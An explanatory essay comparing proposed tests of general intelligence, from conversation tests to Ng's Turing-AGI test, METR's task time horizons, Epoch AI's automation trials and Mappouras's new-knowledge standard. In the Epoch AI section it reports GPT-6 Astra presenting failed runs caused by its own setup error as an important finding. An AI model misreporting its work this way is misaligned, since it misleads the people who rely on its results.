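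The clause no longer seems to be in force. The companies said in February 2026 that the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. But on 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement under which its payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention the panel or say outright that the AGI clause has ended, but Willison and The Verge both concluded that it has.

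Less than five months later, after the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society objected that neither man had specified a definition or a test, and that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. Even if the October terms had still applied, the panel might not have settled the matter, because it could act only after OpenAI declared AGI. Android Authority's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reported that the company was not officially calling Astra AGI.

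## The gap between conversing and doing independent work

People who hold the third view want to see a system do a job before they accept any verdict from a jury or expert panel that it is generally intelligent.

A witness in a conversation test could describe how to do a task without having to do it. For example, most freshmen could sensibly discuss how to organise a weekend trip for 30 members of a hiking club, including how to compare two coach companies, how much to charge, and what to do about a member who can't pay. Running the trip is harder, though it doesn't take expertise. The organiser has to plan what to book first, use a spreadsheet and a booking site, notice that the hostel has charged for 33 beds, and find another coach when the company cancels on Thursday. By the second trip, the organiser should also have learned which members always pay late.

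When people can describe how to do a task, we can usually assume they can do it. We have much less experience of whether this holds for machines, and that experience is mixed.

### Three tests of work

The Stanford computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an employment test in 2005. To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. The test measures progress by the share of those jobs that machines can do acceptably, which avoids an all-or-nothing verdict. But a thousand separate programs, each built for one job, could score highly without any of them being generally intelligent. Nilsson wanted researchers to instead build general-purpose systems that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs.

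Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term AGI, suggested a robot student test in 2012. A robot passes if it enrols at a university, takes classes as human students do and earns a degree. A robot that could converse like a freshman would still have to hand in coursework, contribute to group projects and recover from a failed exam. One weakness of the test is that a language model may know much of the syllabus before it enrols, so its degree would be poorer evidence of learning than a person's.

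Andrew Ng's Turing-AGI Test, proposed in January 2026 in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, would take days instead of years. The subject, either an AI system or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and the video-call program Zoom. A judge designs several days of work for the subject to do on it. In Ng's example, the subject trains as a call centre operator, then takes calls while receiving feedback. The AI passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human.

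Ng keeps Turing's human judge and the element of surprise. The judge can choose any job and doesn't reveal it in advance, whereas developers can tune their models to a benchmark with fixed questions. But Ng drops the deception. The Loebner Prize had shown that a program needed to fake typing errors to fool judges, and Ng considers useful work a better goal than fooling people.

Ng does not say how many jobs an AI must do to pass, and one job is a small sample of what people can do. By Dennett's reasoning, if nobody knew that the job would be call centre work, a system that learned it in a day could probably have learned many similar jobs. It would still be risky to infer that the system could also design a poster or plan an experiment.

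### Why good answers may not add up to finished work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, distinguishes long tasks from long series of short ones. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split up the problems. Debugging a complex system is a better example of a long task, because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what came before. By this distinction, two hours of freshman-level questions are mostly a one-minute task done 120 times.

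The difference matters because mistakes accumulate in a long task. A witness who gets the Australian summer wrong can still give a good answer about broken promises. If the trip organiser books the wrong weekend, every later booking is wrong too. Suppose a task has 100 steps, a system gets each one right 99% of the time, and any error ruins the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of success is:

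0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

In a conversation, the same reliability would produce 99 good answers out of 100 on average, and the judge would be impressed.

A system that notices and repairs its errors can do much better. The table shows its chance of finishing if it still makes mistakes on 1% of steps but corrects some of them in time.

| Errors corrected | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
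| None | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| Nine in ten | 99% | 90% | 37% |

A system that corrects nine in ten of its errors can do tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. People also make many errors, and they finish long jobs largely because they notice those errors.

Starting again can also help. With a 37% chance of success per attempt, the system has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. But it needs a reliable way to tell which attempt succeeded. Programmers can often use automatic tests for this, while the trip organiser can't try out five versions of the weekend before choosing one.

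### How METR measures time horizons

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's main measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. The length is how long a skilled person needs, not how long the model works. METR finds it as follows:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Their successful attempts determine the length of most tasks, and experts estimate the rest.
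2. An AI agent, meaning a model with tools for acting on a computer, makes six independent attempts at each task.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% success. At 80% success, its horizon was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post. If we fit the kind of curve METR uses to those two points, GPT-5 has about a 94% chance of completing a five-minute task and about a 26% chance of completing an eight-hour one. A judge who set only five-minute tasks would have found GPT-5 very reliable.

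GPT-5's results also show that independent slips explain only some of its failures. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a coin flip, it would succeed on all six attempts for fewer than 2% of tasks. Some tasks evidently required something GPT-5 couldn't do, so further attempts would not have helped.

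### The November 2026 update

METR's older tasks became too easy for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, but with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR therefore added much longer tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That is more than three working days, compared with about an hour in March 2025. Horizons on METR's tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried its coding and optimisation tasks.

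The trend is more certain than the number of hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size would move a 27-hour horizon to about 12 or 62 hours.

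Equal multiples of task length don't always mean equal progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compares 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. In that comparison, difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

These results may not fully carry over to work that requires judgment, which METR's update also tested. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One explanation is that developers can train models by trial and error more easily when a computer can check the result, as in coding and mathematics.

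METR warns that even an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI can automate every job. Its tasks are unusually clear and self-contained, and its human testers were closer to new hires than to employees who know a project well. Most jobs also involve other people and have results that no program can score. In earlier work, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders assessed the whole result instead of using automatic tests.

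Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, Naam finds that horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark estimates are Naam's extrapolations from a benchmark index, so the ratios don't directly test METR's measurements. Some of the employees' requests may also have been impossible for anyone to fulfil. Even so, a 33-fold difference is too large to dismiss, and it agrees with METR's finding about messy tasks.

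### AI models doing Epoch AI's work

The research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks based on its own staff's jobs, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) say they graded the results by the standards they apply to human employees, and that only a score of 100% would make it acceptable to hand a task over. The leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

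A score of 65% doesn't mean the models had done 65% of the job. Every piece of work still needed revision or would have been rejected, and the models may have earned most of their marks on the easier parts. For example, they could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments someone could run.

In one example of an unnoticed error, GPT-6 Astra set other models' output limit too low while running a pilot experiment, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. This ordinary setup mistake led to a false conclusion that no amount of care in the later steps could have corrected.

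Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI repeated the study in November with six newer models, and again none met its employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tied on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which makes it harder for them to find their mistakes.

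Passing a threshold can still make a sudden difference. Epoch AI removed one task, producing a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt, and the staff now partly automate that step. Averages can hide this change. A model may improve for months while people still have to check its work, and then take over the task.

Employees at one small research organisation are not typical workers, and 11 tasks are a small sample, so the results are better evidence about whether AI can replace those employees than about general intelligence. But they support the more general warning in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) that a higher benchmark score does not reliably show that a system is better at real work.

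### Passing without working and working without passing

A system can be good at conversation but poor at independent work, or the reverse. GPT-4.5 passed as human in a three-party test in 2025. At the time, even the best model METR had measured could complete only about half of the programming tasks that take a person about an hour, and fewer of the longer ones. If general intelligence includes the ability to finish long tasks, GPT-4.5 passed the test without being generally intelligent.

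Today's models can often finish tasks that would take a skilled person more than a day, but a judge might spot them immediately in a chat. Getting better at software does not remove the polished style that counted against GPT-4.5 when it had no persona prompt. There is little direct evidence on the newest models. When AGI Society compares GPT-6 Astra with proposed tests of general intelligence, it relies on results from earlier GPT models for the imitation game.

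These two cases are not equally strong objections to treating conversation as evidence of general intelligence. GPT-4.5's pass shows that a model can converse convincingly without being able to finish long tasks. A modern model that failed because of its style could probably still explain the genie joke, so its failure would be weak evidence of how well it can converse.

### Two replies in defence of conversation

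A defender of conversation tests can reply that people do a lot of work through text. A judge could paste the hiking club's accounts into the chat and ask the witness to find the mistake, then forward the coach company's cancellation and ask for a new budget. Turing's examples include small pieces of work, such as a sum and a chess problem. Ng's test also takes place entirely through a computer.

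This is a good reply to anyone who thinks typed messages can't show the ability to work. The usual tests lack tools, enough time, and a judge who checks the result. Judges in the recent trials had only five or fifteen minutes and seldom set tasks. A test with tools, more time and such a judge would be close to Ng's, especially if the machine no longer had to seem human.

Another reply is that many intelligent people could not do these jobs. A good nurse who has never programmed would have a time horizon near zero on METR's tasks, and most adults would fail Epoch AI's. A ten-year-old could not hold any of Nilsson's jobs. Failing a work test, like failing a conversation test, is therefore weak evidence against general intelligence.

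Passing a work test also needs careful interpretation. Payroll software does work that once employed many clerks, but nobody considers it generally intelligent. A work test provides the best evidence when the system has to learn an unfamiliar job that most people could also learn. This is why the training period in Ng's example is useful, although Ng requires the system to match a *skilled* human, which is more than general intelligence needs. The hiking trip would be a fairer standard because an ordinary freshman could manage it, and it still requires planning, using tools and correcting mistakes.

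### Creating new knowledge

In *Turing Test 2.0*, Mappouras (2025) wants a machine to do more than work that people already know how to do. The paper divides a system's information into two kinds. Functional information (*F*), such as instructions or trained skills, lets the system do something. Non-functional information (*N*) is information the system has but can't yet use.

A system can gain functional information from a teacher, but Mappouras argues that teaching only passes on what somebody already has. Science advances because people also create new functional information. A generally intelligent system must therefore be able to extract something useful, *i*, from its own non-functional information and keep it:

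*F*′ = *F* ∪ *i*, where *i* comes from *N* and was not already in *F*

Mappouras's example is Turing's work on the German Enigma cipher during the Second World War. Turing knew how the machine worked and had intercepted messages, but could not break the daily settings fast enough. The messages contained predictable phrases, such as weather reports. Once Turing saw how to use these phrases, he had a method that worked on later messages too.

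In a valid test, the information needed for the task must be among the system's non-functional information and must not already be functional. The system may receive no outside help except being told whether an attempt succeeded. It passes if it can then do the task consistently, so a lucky guess doesn't count. Passing any one such test is enough.

The mathematical proofs of 2026 seem to be strong candidates for new knowledge. AGI Society reports that OpenAI credits an internal model with one of them, a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. If correct, the proof is new knowledge in the ordinary sense, because the model had no existing solution to copy and mathematicians can use the result.

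Whether it satisfies Mappouras's rules is less clear:

- **Was the information already functional?** The proof was new, but the model may have known all the techniques in it. Nobody can list what a large model is able to use, so it is hard to say whether combining known techniques in a new way counts.
- **Did the model have outside help?** Mappouras allows only a verdict of success or failure. A hint from a researcher, or a detailed error message from a proof checker, would break the rule.
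- **Did the model keep what it found?** A model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so it starts the next session without the proof. It could still pass if it can find the proof again reliably, or if saved notes count as part of the system.

The last condition matters most for the third view, because an employee who solved a problem on Monday and had to solve it again on Tuesday would not be learning on the job. Saved notes could make up for much of this in practice, and forbidding them seems unfair when people use notebooks.

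Mappouras's standard also does little to test breadth. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned to play chess far better than any person by playing against itself, knowing only the rules and who had won each game. It arguably created new functional information and kept it, but it could not do everyday tasks such as making a booking. A proof by a language model is better evidence of general intelligence than AlphaZero's chess, mainly because the same kind of model can also do many other things.

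### The claim that AGI has arrived

GPT-6 Astra's release in September 2026 showed how much depends on the choice of test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes Greg Brockman suggesting that people might look back and decide that AGI was created "about this time", possibly with this model. The article also reports that independent researchers and benchmark creators object that Astra's record scores depend on heavy optimisation of its prompts.

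Since neither Brockman nor Jensen Huang had named a test, AGI Society measured Astra against tests researchers had already proposed, including Nilsson's and the robot student test. One of Astra's best results was on ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzles without instructions, where it needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is evidence that Astra can work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation, which Ng's test would also require. But the organisation that runs the puzzles cautions that even a near-perfect score is not proof of AGI.

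On tests that more closely resemble work, Astra scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. It had not been tested directly on other proposed abilities. Gary Marcus responded to Huang by citing ten very different tasks that he and the researcher Miles Brundage had proposed. Under their proposal, success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality.

Two months after Brockman's remark, Astra's successor did not meet Epoch AI's standard for employees on any task. This counts against the claim if AGI means doing most professional work as well as people in those professions. If AGI means only the competence of an ordinary adult, Epoch AI's tasks are too specialised to settle the question, and it would be more informative to test whether a model can learn a simple job over several days.
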